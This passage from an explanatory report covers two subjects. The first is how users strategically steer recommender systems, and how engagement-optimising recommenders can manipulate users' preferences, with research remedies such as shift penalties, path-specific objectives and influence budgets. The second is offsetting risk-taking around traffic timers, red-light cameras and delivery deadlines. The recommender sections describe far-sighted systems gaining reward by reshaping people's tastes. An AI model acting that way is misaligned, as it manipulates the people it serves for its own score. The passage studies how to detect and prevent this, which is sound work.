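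People who read about likes rated 2.9 more songs than the third group, and people who read about listening time rated 3.0 fewer. The likes group averaged 11.7 ratings and the listening-time group averaged 6.4. The promise of recommendations also led to 3.6 more ratings, 3.0 more skips within a song's first five seconds and 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls, and people spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. A recommender that treated quick skips as a sign of dislike would have scored these participants' songs as worse, although everyone's songs came from the same pool.

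Participants might have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, which could explain why those who read about likes used the like button more. It doesn't explain why those who read about listening time used the button less, since their instructions never mentioned it, or why the promise of recommendations changed so many kinds of behaviour at once.

Other results are weaker. People who read about listening time varied it more from song to song, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. People who were promised recommendations also did not respond more strongly to being told what the algorithm tracked, although one might expect them to. The experiment therefore clearly shows that beliefs about an algorithm change what people click, but it is weaker evidence that people work out the best way to train it.

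In a survey afterwards, about 47 per cent of participants described trying to shape what their own apps recommend. That figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT sort the written answers, and its counts varied a lot between runs. One participant pressed "like" on a Blink-182 song they hated, to get more punk recommendations. Another leaves the room while disliked videos play, so that YouTube can't work out their taste.

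### How people give feedback on real platforms

For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Xiaohongshu, most of them aged 18 to 25. Researchers usually separate explicit feedback, such as pressing "Not interested", from implicit feedback, such as watching a video to the end. Li and colleagues add *intentional implicit feedback*, meaning ordinary actions that people take to send the algorithm a message. The table lists the most common ones, each with a meaning that an operator could easily miss.

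| Action | People who reported it | Obvious reading | Another reading from the interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Swiping past or ignoring a post** | 20 | Dislikes the topic | Has seen too much of it lately |
| **Starting a new search** | 19 | Wants that information | Wants to push other material out of the feed |
| **Clicking on a post** | 14 | Wants to see this post | Wants more posts like it |
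| **Leaving the app for a while** | 12 | Has lost interest | Is letting the recommendations "cool down" |

The "Not interested" button had 21 users, about as many as swiping, but some found that they had to press it several times before it had much effect. Others avoided it out of consideration for strangers. One woman feared that if many people pressed it, a post might not reach those who needed it, so she swiped past instead. Designers therefore can't assume that users will press the button whenever a post doesn't interest them.

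Interviews with 34 people show that the same action can mean opposite things, an ambiguity that a larger sample of clicks would not resolve. The interviews can't establish how common each habit is.

### A signalling game between user and recommender

Haupt and colleagues modelled these tactics as a *signalling game*, in which people choose actions partly for what others will infer from them. In Li and colleagues' summary, new users first choose what to watch or play, knowing that the system will learn from it. The system then uses this imperfect record to decide what to recommend. In equilibrium, different types of user behave in clearly different ways. Cen and colleagues report that, in this model, users may also exaggerate how they differ from other groups, which affects minorities in particular.

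An example with invented numbers shows why. A music service gives new users a 20-hour trial. Half the users are jazz fans, who would naturally spend 11 of those hours on jazz, and half are pop fans, who would spend 9. Because people share accounts or fall asleep with the music on, the recorded hours of jazz can be off by up to three in either direction, and every error in that range is equally likely. If the service classifies anyone with more than 10 recorded hours of jazz as a jazz fan, it misclassifies a third of each group.

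Suppose a user gains 12 from being classified correctly and loses 1 for each hour spent on the less appealing music. One more hour of jazz cuts a jazz fan's risk of being misclassified by a sixth, which is worth 2. Jazz fans therefore increase their jazz listening to 13 hours, where the risk disappears, and pop fans reduce theirs to 7 for the same reason.

The service now classifies everyone correctly but estimates less accurately how much jazz they want. If it fills later playlists in proportion to the record, a typical jazz fan gets 65 per cent jazz instead of the 55 they prefer.

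Now suppose that nine in ten users are pop fans. If people behave naturally, a user with between 8 and 12 hours of jazz could belong to either group, and the service makes the fewest mistakes by treating all such users as pop fans. With the threshold at 12 hours, pop fans can play whatever they like and still be classified correctly. Only the jazz fans, who are the minority, have to change what they play, because they need 15 hours of jazz to be sure of being classified correctly.

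These listeners want accurate decisions from the recommender, unlike the sellers who inflated their scores to win a badge whether or not they deserved it. Making the recommender harder to influence would therefore often work against its users.

### Using clicks as data anyway

Clicks remain useful, but they show only how users behave under one algorithm, given what they believe about it. Cen and colleagues give the example of a new ranking that increases likes. Users might be clicking "like" more often because the recommendations got worse and they are trying to correct them, though the operator would normally count the increase as a success.

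In the music experiment, a few words of explanation changed the number of ratings by 80 per cent. An operator should therefore record when it changes its help pages, labels or buttons, and should be cautious about comparing clicks from before and after each change. News stories about how the algorithm works, which the operator doesn't control, could have the same effect.

Giving people a better way to say what they want also helps. If "Not interested" worked on the first press, and a separate button meant "I like this, but show me less of it", fewer people would need to skip things they enjoy to send the same message. Cen and colleagues suggest that letting users help set their recommendations could improve cooperation, but their experiment did not test this.

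### When the system can change what people want

Better buttons do nothing about the second problem. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the usual model of a system that acts step by step, where a fixed reward function scores each step. They add the person's cognitive state, w, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. If the system takes action a when the world is in state s, the next world state and cognitive state follow from

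T(s′, w′ | s, w, a)

This gives the probability of each possible pair s′ and w′, so the system's action can change the person as well as the world. The reward for the step, R_w(s, a, s′), depends on w, so the same step can get one score from the person as they were before it and another from the person as they are afterward, and someone has to choose which score to use.

Suppose a video service will show a viewer either two evenings of documentaries or two evenings of celebrity clips. At first, the viewer rates an evening of documentaries 6 and an evening of clips 2. Watching documentaries doesn't change these ratings, but after one evening of clips, the viewer rates clips 12 and documentaries 1.

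| Tastes used to judge the plan | Documentaries twice | Clips twice |
|---|---|---|
| **Those at the start** | 6 + 6 = 12 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| **Those held on each evening** | 6 + 6 = 12 | 2 + 12 = 14 |
| **Those the viewer ends up with** | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 + 12 = 24 |

The viewer's earlier preferences favour documentaries, and the later ones favour clips. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement uses the middle row, because it adds up clicks as they happen, so it would choose clips. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, it would gain by steering the viewer instead of learning what the viewer enjoys.

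The first row is not obviously right. If the clips were operas, the same numbers would describe somebody who found the first evening hard going and then came to love opera, a change most people would be glad of. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story can make the same influence in their own examples look desirable. An operator cannot tell from the mathematics alone which kind of change it is causing.

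Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem in general. A service optimized only for the first evening would choose documentaries, since 6 is more than 2. But clickbait also attracts clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later, so a short-sighted system has a strong incentive to use it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring systems that plan further ahead.

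It is still uncertain how much real recommenders change people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomised study in which people gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election. Those who gave it up followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. This is good evidence that using Facebook affects people, but it doesn't separate the effect of the ranking from the effects of everything else on the platform, including their friends.

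### Judging by the tastes people started with

The simplest remedy is to use the first row of the table every time. Let xₜ be what the person watches at step t, and let V(xₜ; w) be its value to someone with tastes w. The system then maximises

Σ V(xₜ; w₀)

where w₀ stands for the tastes at the start and Σ means a sum over all steps. The system gains nothing by making the viewer easier to please, because the new tastes never enter the score.

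This also blocks changes that people would welcome, so the future opera lover keeps getting documentaries. In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a man called Bob may believe conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences. If he does, the best policy under this rule is to keep showing him conspiracy material, and to draw him back in if he later loses interest by himself. Asking him again every month may not help, because if the system has kept him convinced, he will keep asking for more.

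The rule doesn't even guarantee that people keep the tastes they had. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimized for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there despite his complaints.

### Penalising the shift

A gentler approach allows for some change and charges the system for the rest. An *induced preference shift* is a change in what a person wants that the system's own actions caused. To measure one, an operator needs a baseline, which is an estimate of the tastes the person would have had otherwise. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measure the shift as

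Σ [V(xₜ; wₜ) − V(xₜ; bₜ)]

Here wₜ is the person's tastes under the recommender and bₜ is their baseline tastes. If the viewer would have stayed a documentary fan, two evenings of clips are worth 14 by actual tastes and 4 by baseline tastes, a shift of 10.

The researchers use two baselines, the person's initial tastes and their "natural" ones, meaning those they would develop if a recommender picked items at random. Their training objective combines both with ordinary engagement:

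Σ [V(xₜ; wₜ) + m × V(xₜ; w₀) + n × V(xₜ; bₜ)]

The weights m and n determine how much the baselines matter. A plan now scores well only if the person would also have valued it without the system's influence.

An operator never sees anyone's tastes directly, so the method estimates them in three steps:

1. Train a model on past records to predict what each person will choose next, by way of an estimate of their current tastes.
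2. Use the model to simulate how those tastes would develop under a new recommender and under the random one.
3. Train the new recommender on these simulated people, with the combined objective.

All of the results come from simulation. The researchers programmed users to drift towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, and to behave more predictably with some tastes than with others, so a recommender could gain by changing their tastes. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users for recommenders trained directly on those users. Recommenders with a penalty have m and n set to 1.

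| Recommender | Value by actual tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted** | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| **Far-sighted** | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| **Short-sighted, with penalty** | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| **Far-sighted, with penalty** | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by giving people things they would once have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this but cut engagement by 30 per cent. The paper calls this loss slight, but it would be large for a company that relies on advertising. The penalised systems were trained to increase the numbers in the last two columns, so their gains there are not very surprising.

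In practice, an operator would have to rely on the learned model, as in the three steps above. Recommenders trained that way did almost as well in the simulation. However, the model overestimated the value of the harmful, far-sighted recommender as judged by users' natural tastes, giving 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised systems above the others, so it may be more useful for comparing recommenders than for deciding whether one is safe.

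The method also depends on knowing how tastes lead to choices. The researchers assumed a standard formula for this, and their estimates stayed fairly accurate when the formula was somewhat wrong. But none of the simulated users pressed "like" to influence what the recommender would show them next. If real users do, the model will wrongly count some of this behavior as changes in taste.

### Removing the incentive

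*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) tries to remove the system's incentive to change people. It calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A recommendation can increase engagement directly, because the person likes the item, or indirectly, by changing what the person likes. The paper proposes rewarding the system only for the direct effect.

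To do this, the designer picks a default action and works out how the person's tastes would have developed under it. The system then scores every other action as if the tastes had developed that way. For a recommender, this comes to maximising

Σ V(xₜ; bₜ)

with bₜ now standing for tastes under the default. Unlike judging by initial tastes, this lets the standard change over time, as long as the change would have happened anyway. And unlike the penalty, it gives the system no credit at all for enjoyment that depends on tastes it created.

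The system can still change people by accident. Suppose the viewer had originally rated clips 7 instead of 2. Clips would then beat documentaries by 14 to 12 on the original tastes, so the system would choose them on that basis, and the viewer would still become a clip fan. Farquhar and colleagues accept this. Their method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to be bad, and they say that proving stability is an open problem. Beliefs that can survive ordinary exposure to competing opinions might be stable enough, while a teenager's sleep habits might not be.

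Measurement is also difficult. To score a second evening of clips, the operator needs to know how much the viewer would enjoy it with the tastes they would have had after spending the first evening on the default. No experiment can put the same person in both positions. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify these quantities except for effects one step ahead, so the operator needs a trusted causal model to estimate them.

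Both this method and the penalty depend on the baseline, as the video example shows. In the second column of figures below, the viewer would have become a clip fan by the second evening anyway, perhaps because the random or default feed also contains clips.

| Remedy | Tastes would have stayed the same | Tastes would have changed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Initial tastes** | Documentaries 12, clips 4 | Documentaries 12, clips 4 |
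| **Penalty, equal weights** | Documentaries 36, clips 22 | Documentaries 31, clips 32 |
| **Path-specific objective** | Documentaries 12, clips 4 | Documentaries 7, clips 14 |

A company that wanted to show clips would only have to argue for the second baseline. It would be hard to prove wrong, because a feed has no natural state. Random, chronological and most-popular feeds would each lead to different tastes. People also don't necessarily want to be without a recommender. Three of the people Li and colleagues interviewed had switched off personalisation, and all three switched it back on because the feed had become much less relevant.

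### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran would limit the amount of influence whatever its cause. They compare the average tastes expected under the system with those expected under a baseline system, and call the distance between the two at time t the divergence, Δ(t). A system is acceptable only if

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

B limits the total divergence over the whole period, and δ limits it at any one time. These limits apply to the accidental changes that a path-specific objective allows. The proposal is still purely theoretical, and the paper leaves open how to measure distance and how large B and δ should be.

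Suppose a viewer's taste for clips would stay at 2 on a ten-point scale under the baseline, B is 5 and δ is 2. A feed that raises it to 3, then 4, then 5 over three weeks has divergences of 1, 2 and 3, or 6 in total, and fails both tests. A feed that raises it to 3.5 in the first week and keeps it there has a divergence of 1.5 each week, or 4.5 in total, and passes both.

Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to restrict how fast tastes change, but the formula restricts how far tastes are from the baseline, so it allows the sudden jump. To limit speed, an operator would have to cap the change in divergence from one week to the next. The formula also uses averages, so opposite shifts can cancel out. If an operator applied it to all users together, a feed that pushed half of them three points one way and half three points the other would show no divergence. The operator has to calculate divergence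 separately for each person, or at least for each group.

A budget also treats good and bad changes alike, so learning to love opera uses up as much of it as becoming hooked on gossip. Kanwal and Tran recognise this and suggest choosing the baseline to fit the purpose, such as the influence of a human tutor for an educational system. They also accept that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable where a person's existing course is harmful, as in addiction. They would also test whether people endorse the outcome in retrospect. But the system has already influenced the people making that judgement, so the clip fan would give two evenings of clips the highest rating.

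Carroll and colleagues considered a stricter test that avoids this problem. The system may act only if every version of the person that it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This rules out turning documentary fans into clip fans, but it also rules out opera, because two evenings of it still score 4 against 12 by the viewer's original tastes. The researchers concede that in many settings the test would permit only inaction.

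The formulas don't account for people wanting to change. Somebody who signs up for a course called "Opera for beginners" has little enthusiasm for opera today but clearly wants to have more. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express such a wish. A recommender could ask users how they want their tastes to change. An operator might keep a tight limit on influence in general but relax it for subjects that a user has chosen to explore, with an easy way to stop. This wouldn't settle every case, since a feed can also influence what people sign up for, but it would allow much of the growth that the other rules block.

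### Users who ration themselves

Users can also protect their own tastes by using the recommender less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model a person whose opinion lies between −1 and 1. After each click, the new opinion is

α × original opinion + β × latest opinion + (1 − α − β) × opinion in the recommended item

If the person doesn't click, the last term disappears and the other two weights grow in proportion.

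Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, and a person who firmly opposes a new law (−1) keeps getting articles in favour of it (+1). If they read everything, their opinion moves to 0, then 0.2, then 0.24, and settles at 0.25, mildly in favour. If they then stop reading, it falls back to −0.5, then −0.8, then −0.92. Someone who gradually gives up the feed returns to their original view, while someone who cuts back only when their opinion has moved too far can keep the change within a limit they choose and still enjoy some of the articles.

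A second paper, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), adds friends who keep reading their own feeds and pass the influence on to the user. Each time the user's opinion is too far from where it started, the user divides their chance of clicking by a fixed number. This reduces the expected drift, and the user is better off if they care enough about keeping their opinions. But if the friends' opinions and the recommendations are both far enough from the user's starting opinion, the user's chance of clicking falls towards zero. The user can end up abandoning the feed while their friends continue to change the user's mind.

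These results come from mathematical analysis and simulation, and they depend on the convenient assumption that people return to their old opinions once they stop reading and know exactly how far they have moved. A real person whose views have changed may believe, perhaps correctly, that they have learned something. The model also treats the original opinion as the one to protect, so it has the same weakness as judging by initial tastes.

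Real users do take breaks, as 12 of Li and colleagues' interviewees did, but they mostly described repetitive or irrelevant recommendations rather than a fear of changing their minds. Limiting one's own use also takes effort, which is one argument for better interface defaults and for laws against addictive design. When clicks fall, the cause may be users who like the content but want less of it, and for them an operator would be wrong to respond with something more tempting.

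### Ranking by what people say they want

If clicks mislead and tastes can be steered, an operator could ask people what they want and rank accordingly. Recent studies suggest that this would change feeds considerably. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults arrange their own news feeds and compared the results with a feed built to maximise engagement. On a similarity measure that gave most weight to the top of the list, the participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, so participants tended not to put the engagement feed's top items first.

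In this study, the feeds that participants arranged exposed them to opposing political views about as much as the engagement feed did, and participants said they wanted this exposure. This is some evidence against the common worry that people left to choose will shut out views they dislike. The engagement feed also gave less weight to trustworthiness at the top of the list than participants' feeds did. However, all the feeds drew on the same limited pool of posts, and participants arranged their feeds once for researchers rather than using them day to day.

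*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) makes its test more realistic by using people's own Twitter timelines. Participants install a browser extension that collects posts from their "For You" feed, and they answer a questionnaire about their values. They then see two unlabelled feeds of twenty posts side by side, one in Twitter's order and the other ranked by their values. Because Twitter's algorithm has already chosen the posts, the test only covers reordering them and can't show what a feed built on people's values from the beginning would contain.

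Many people find it hard to describe the feed they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) uses an interview to prompt participants to think about topics, things to avoid and the general experience they want. They then compare a feed built from their answers with a baseline. The study builds these feeds in two ways, and each participant rates a feed built in only one of them. The study can therefore test whether people prefer such a feed to the baseline, but it can't directly compare the two methods.

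Stated interests may be especially useful where a ranking affects public decisions. *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting* (2026) considers city schemes in which residents propose and choose projects, sometimes from hundreds or thousands of proposals. Its ranking uses residents' declared interests, boosts proposals that few people have seen and limits how many proposals each resident can reject. In a simulation based on data from Munich, this roughly doubled support across different groups and was harder to manipulate than the city's existing list of most-discussed proposals. The simulated residents' interests were only broad topic categories, and the ranking has not yet been tested with real people.

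None of these studies changed a live platform's ranking for weeks at a time. They are good evidence that people asked to choose a feed choose something other than what an engagement-based ranking would give them. They don't show whether people would still prefer that feed after a month or would drift to a competitor with a more tempting one, which is the first thing an operator with revenue to protect will ask.

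Stated preferences also go out of date. Some people Li and colleagues interviewed had picked topics of interest on their platform, but either didn't notice that they could edit the list later or saw no need to. A feed that relied on such a list would reflect their initial tastes. Kanwal and Tran point out that how a question is asked can affect the answer, so asking is itself a small influence. An operator can repeat the same question periodically, with the same wording, and include some people who have recently had a different feed or taken a break. If their answers differ sharply from those of regular users, the feed may be changing what people say they want.

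## Checking whether people take new risks

People adapt to a feed by clicking and skipping, which rarely hurts anybody. They adapt to a traffic signal or a delivery deadline by speeding up, braking hard or running a red light, and those responses can kill. *Offsetting behaviour* is new risk-taking that cancels part or all of a safety gain. An operator can look for it in five steps:

1. List what people can now gain by hurrying, holding back or evading a rule.
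2. For each gain, name the harm that pursuing it could cause, and who would suffer it.
3. Measure every type of harm, including types that the change was not supposed to affect.
4. Weight each type by its severity.
5. Measure again once people have had time to learn.

The first two steps need no data, so the operator can complete them before changing anything. The table does this for four common levers.

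| Lever | What people can gain | Possible harm | Who suffers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timer showing when the light will change** | Getting through by speeding up | Hitting a car that stops | Both drivers, especially the one in front |
| **Camera that catches red-light running** | Avoiding a fine by braking hard | A collision from behind | Both drivers |
| **Very short green** | Avoiding another long wait by running the red | Hitting crossing traffic | People crossing on their own green |
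| **Delivery deadline** | Avoiding a late penalty by running reds | A crash at a junction | Riders and pedestrians |

The other steps need records of actual harm. Three studies of ordinary roadside devices show how much harm a partial count can miss. None used AI, but a program that sets signals or deadlines can create the same incentives.

### Countdown timers in Toronto

Between November 2006 and December 2008, Toronto added countdown timers to its pedestrian signals, showing the seconds left before the light changed. The city intended them for pedestrians, but drivers could see them too. Kapoor and Magesan (2012), in *Paging Inspector Sands*, examined collision records from 1,794 junctions between 2004 and 2008. The city installed the timers while replacing its signal lamps with more efficient ones, so it chose which junctions came first based on costs rather than past crashes. This made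 the junctions still waiting for a timer a good comparison group.

Collisions rose by 0.012 a month at the average junction, from a base of 0.229. That is an increase of about 5 per cent, or 21.5 more collisions a month across the city. Collisions between cars and pedestrians fell by 0.0032 a month, as the city had hoped, but collisions between cars rose by 0.0117. The numbers of cars and pedestrians using the junctions did not change measurably. Collisions were already falling across Toronto, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested that the timers prevented 0.022 collisions a month at each junction.

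Most of the additional crashes were rear-end collisions, which rose by 0.0108 a month, while minor injuries fell by 0.0027. So the timers added about four rear-end collisions for every minor injury they prevented. If people would accept more than four such collisions to prevent one minor injury, the timers were worth having even though total collisions rose. The ratio is rough because both figures have sizeable margins of error.

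The harm was also greater in the long run than at first. In the version of the analysis that allows drivers longest to adjust, the timers added 0.023 collisions in the month of installation and 0.013 in the next, and the estimate for the third month was slightly below zero. A review in that third month could have concluded that drivers had got used to the timers, but the lasting effect was 0.045 additional collisions a month. This estimate comes from junctions that got their timers early, many of them in a few central areas, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

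Kapoor and Magesan think that drivers who can see how much time is left before the light changes speed up to beat it. In their simple model, two drivers approach from different directions and can crash only if both push ahead. Suppose each driver pushes ahead 2 per cent of the time without a timer. With a timer, both know how much they stand to gain, so each pushes ahead 1 per cent of the time at some moments and 3 per cent at others. They are no more aggressive on average, but they take their risks at the same moments, so the chance that both push ahead rises from 0.04 per cent to an average of 0.05 per cent. The model fits Toronto's rear-end collisions less well, because those happen when one driver speeds up and the driver in front stops.

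In *Full transparency is not always a good thing* (2014), Kapoor and Magesan report that the timers did the most harm at junctions with few past collisions and may have reduced collisions at the most dangerous ones.

### Red-light cameras in Houston

A camera that catches red-light running gives drivers a reason to stop even when stopping is dangerous. Engineers use the term *dilemma zone* for the stretch of road where a driver can neither stop safely nor reach the junction before the red without accelerating. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour). If the driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 52.5 metres to stop. During a three-second yellow, it covers only 45 metres if it keeps its speed. A driver between 45 and 52.5 metres from the junction when the yellow appears is in the zone, and the prospect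 of a fine encourages that driver to brake hard.

Houston began using cameras in 2006 and eventually had them at 66 junctions. Voters narrowly banned them in November 2010, and the city switched them off immediately. Gallagher and Fisher (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks*, used 12 years of police records to study what happened next. According to their summary of the work, they compared the camera junctions with Houston junctions that had never had cameras, and with camera junctions in Dallas, which had no such vote.

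After the switch-off, angle collisions, in which one car typically hits the side of another, rose by about 26 per cent, while all other collisions fell by 19 per cent. These figures come from *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras* (Morel, 2020), a summary from the journal's publisher. If 42 of every 100 collisions before the switch-off had been angle collisions, the total would have barely changed, because angle collisions would have risen to 53 and the others would have fallen from 58 to 47.

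Gallagher and Fisher found no evidence that the cameras had reduced total collisions or injuries, and weighting injuries by severity did not change the result. Angle collisions were about a fifth less common while the cameras were running, so an operator who counted only those would have judged the cameras a success. The study can't rule out a small overall benefit, and Gallagher thinks cameras could still help at junctions where angle collisions are frequent year after year.

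### Death counts on Texas highways

Starting in August 2012, Texas used electronic highway signs to tell drivers how many people had died on the state's roads that year. Unlike a steering system, the signs address drivers directly, but they are a useful contrast because drivers gain nothing obvious by reacting dangerously.

The state displayed the count for only one week a month, so researchers could measure its effect. In a working paper, Hall and Madsen (2020) studied 886 signs and compared each stretch of road with itself at different times. For example, they might compare crashes between 2 and 3 p.m. on a Thursday in the campaign week with crashes in the same hour on the month's other Thursdays. They found no comparable rise on the roads leading up to the signs, or in the equivalent weeks before the campaign began.

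The published version, *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* (2022), reports that during campaign weeks crashes rose by 1.52 per cent in the five kilometres after a sign and by 1.35 per cent in the ten kilometres after it. Not every sign displayed the count throughout those weeks, so the estimated effect of displaying it is larger, at 4.5 per cent over ten kilometres. The paper's rough estimate is that the campaign caused 2,600 additional crashes and 16 deaths a year in Texas.

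### Strategy or distraction

An operator needs to know why people are crashing before choosing a remedy. A driver who races a timer will look for other ways to save time if the operator removes it, while a distracted driver only needs fewer distractions.

| | Toronto timers | Houston cameras | Texas signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What drivers could gain** | Beating the light | Avoiding a fine | Nothing obvious |
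| **Crashes that the device increased** | Mostly rear-end | Types other than angle collisions | Those involving several vehicles |
| **Change over time** | Effect grew | Mix of crashes changed when the fines ended | Effect lasted for five years |
| **Likelier explanation** | Strategy | Strategy | Distraction |

In Houston, ending the fines removed a reason to stop suddenly, and the mix of crashes changed in the expected direction. In Toronto, collisions in which a driver had been following too closely rose by 0.0074 a month, which suggests that drivers kept going as they approached the light.

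The Texas crashes follow a different pattern, increasing more when the signs showed a higher death count, on complex stretches of road, and close to the signs. A driver who weighed the risks should have become more careful after reading a higher number. The signs had no effect on single-vehicle crashes. Hall and Madsen think this fits small lapses, such as drifting out of a lane, which are most dangerous when other cars are near. The message seemed to help on the simplest roads and when the count was low.

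The Texas results also weaken one argument about Toronto. Kapoor and Magesan reason that a distraction should do most harm when it is new, so an effect that grows must have another cause. In Texas, the distraction was still causing crashes after five years. But drivers there saw the message only one week a month, and the number kept changing, so they had less chance to get used to it than Toronto's drivers had with their timers. Distraction also explains a lasting effect more easily than a growing one. Strategy remains the better explanation for Toronto, although distracted drivers can also end up too close to the car in front.

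### The crash record of adaptive signals

Signals that adjust to traffic could make driving safer or more dangerous. Reducing the number of stops leaves fewer chances for rear-end collisions, but drivers on a side road have more reason to run a red light if the signals give them a very short green or a long wait.

The crash record is mostly reassuring. *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (Avelar, Park and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Federal Highway Administration, uses data from three states. In the Florida and Texas results, rear-end crashes fell by 44 per cent and nothing else changed significantly. In Virginia, total crashes fell by 13.3 per cent, fatal and severe crashes by 35.8 per cent, and angle crashes by 39.6 per cent. The fall in total crashes is the least certain of the Virginia results because it was significant only at the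 10 per cent level.

Pennsylvania's results are less favourable. Tang, Gayah and Donnell (2020), in *Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, estimated increases of 7.8 per cent in total crashes and 14.2 per cent in angle crashes, and very slight falls in rear-end crashes and in crashes causing injury or death. None of these changes was statistically significant. The effect did not vary from year to year, so there is no sign that drivers gradually learned to exploit the signals.

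Adaptive signals may also make drivers calmer. In *Evaluating the impact of adaptive signal control technology on driver stress*, Khattak, Fontaine and Boateng (2018) had people drive along two main roads, one with adaptive signals and one with conventional timings. Drivers' heart rates were about ten beats a minute lower on the adaptive road, where they also drove faster and stopped less often. However, the roads may have differed in other ways. Higher speeds also make any collision worse.

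Very short greens are a more specific concern. In *Quantifying Aggressive Driving Behavior at Signalized Intersections Using a Driving Simulator* (2013), Danaf, Abou-Zeid and Kaysi tested students in Beirut. At one junction, the light turned green as the student approached, stayed green for five to seven seconds, and turned red when the student was still 100 metres away. This and two other frustrating events, a blocked junction and other drivers running a red, encouraged students to run red lights and to speed afterwards. A simulator poses no physical danger, so the students may have taken more risks than they would on a road. But Danaf and colleagues cite David Shinar's observations that drivers at real junctions ran more reds when greens were short or reds were long.

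The corridor studies leave several risks unmeasured. They count crashes only on the roads that got new signals, so they miss any increase on streets that receive diverted traffic. Their headline results do not separate pedestrians and cyclists from people in cars, and an average for a whole corridor can hide a dangerous side road. The systems also date from before 2021, so their record doesn't show that a program trained by reinforcement learning would be safe, since it may produce timings that no engineer would have chosen.

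Crashes are also too rare for most operators to check these risks quickly. An operator with 50 junctions and Toronto's crash rate would expect about 137 collisions a year. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 12 in either direction, enough to hide a real increase of 5 per cent, or seven collisions.

Signal detectors can give earlier warnings by recording how many drivers enter on yellow or red and how often a green is too short to clear the queue. The National Academies' *Crash Modification Factors for Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) compared such measures with crash records. It developed formulas that relate crashes to entries on yellow and to uncleared queues, but found no meaningful link between crashes and entries on red. This analysis covered only 23 junction approaches and 335 crashes, so it is weak evidence that running a red is harmless. For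 now, an operator can treat a rise in red-light running as a reason to investigate a junction, but can't convert it into an expected number of crashes.

### Riders racing a deadline

A delivery app can put similar pressure on riders throughout a shift. CUNY Graduate School of Public Health & Health Policy's *NYC delivery workers injured at more than five times the national rate* (2026) describes a September 2026 survey in which workers blamed the apps' control over the pace and conditions of their work for severe effects on their health. Riding through New York traffic would be dangerous under any employer, so the comparison with a national rate doesn't show how many injuries the apps cause. Comparing injuries before and after a platform changed its deadlines would be more informative.

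An app could also tighten its deadlines without anyone intending it to. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes for riders who stop at every red light and 25 for those who don't, and 40 per cent don't stop. An app that sets the deadline at the average past time would allow 28 minutes, so every rider who obeys the lights would be late. If some of them started running red lights, the average would fall and the deadline would get even shorter.

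Delivery platforms in China have begun to change riders' deadlines. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) reports that since late July 2026, an app in parts of Suzhou has measured how long riders wait at red lights and added that time to their deadlines. Three large platforms, Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale and JD Takeaway, have promised trials in parts of Beijing. Platforms have also cut or dropped penalties for lateness, and now show customers a range of arrival times instead of a single time. Xinhua, China's state news agency, quotes a rider who says there is no longer any need to run red lights, but it gives no figures for crashes or violations.

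Adding back the waiting time removes one reason to run red lights, but riders may still earn more by doing so. If they earn a fixed amount per delivery, a rider who cuts each trip from 30 minutes to 25 can complete 2.4 deliveries an hour instead of 2 and earn 20 per cent more. A platform that wants riders to stop at red lights would therefore have to consider pay as well as deadlines, much as a ride-hailing company has to design its surge bonus so that drivers don't gain by refusing trips.

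Regulators have concentrated on giving workers information, a voice and compensation. Chinese guidelines made public in April 2026 require platforms to hear from trade unions and worker representatives when the platforms change how they assign orders, set prices or estimate delivery times. Since July, a national scheme has covered workers injured while carrying out platform orders, at no cost to them, and 34.59 million people had enrolled by the end of that month. Insurance helps injured riders, but it gives platforms a reason to relax deadlines only if their contributions rise with their riders' injuries. In November 2026, Madata.GR's *Νέοι κανόνες για το delivery* (2026) reported on a Greek bill that would give delivery workers a right to contest algorithmic decisions. Such a right could help a rider who lost income by stopping at red lights, but only if the rider could find out why the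 app had reduced their pay.

### How often new risks cancel the gain

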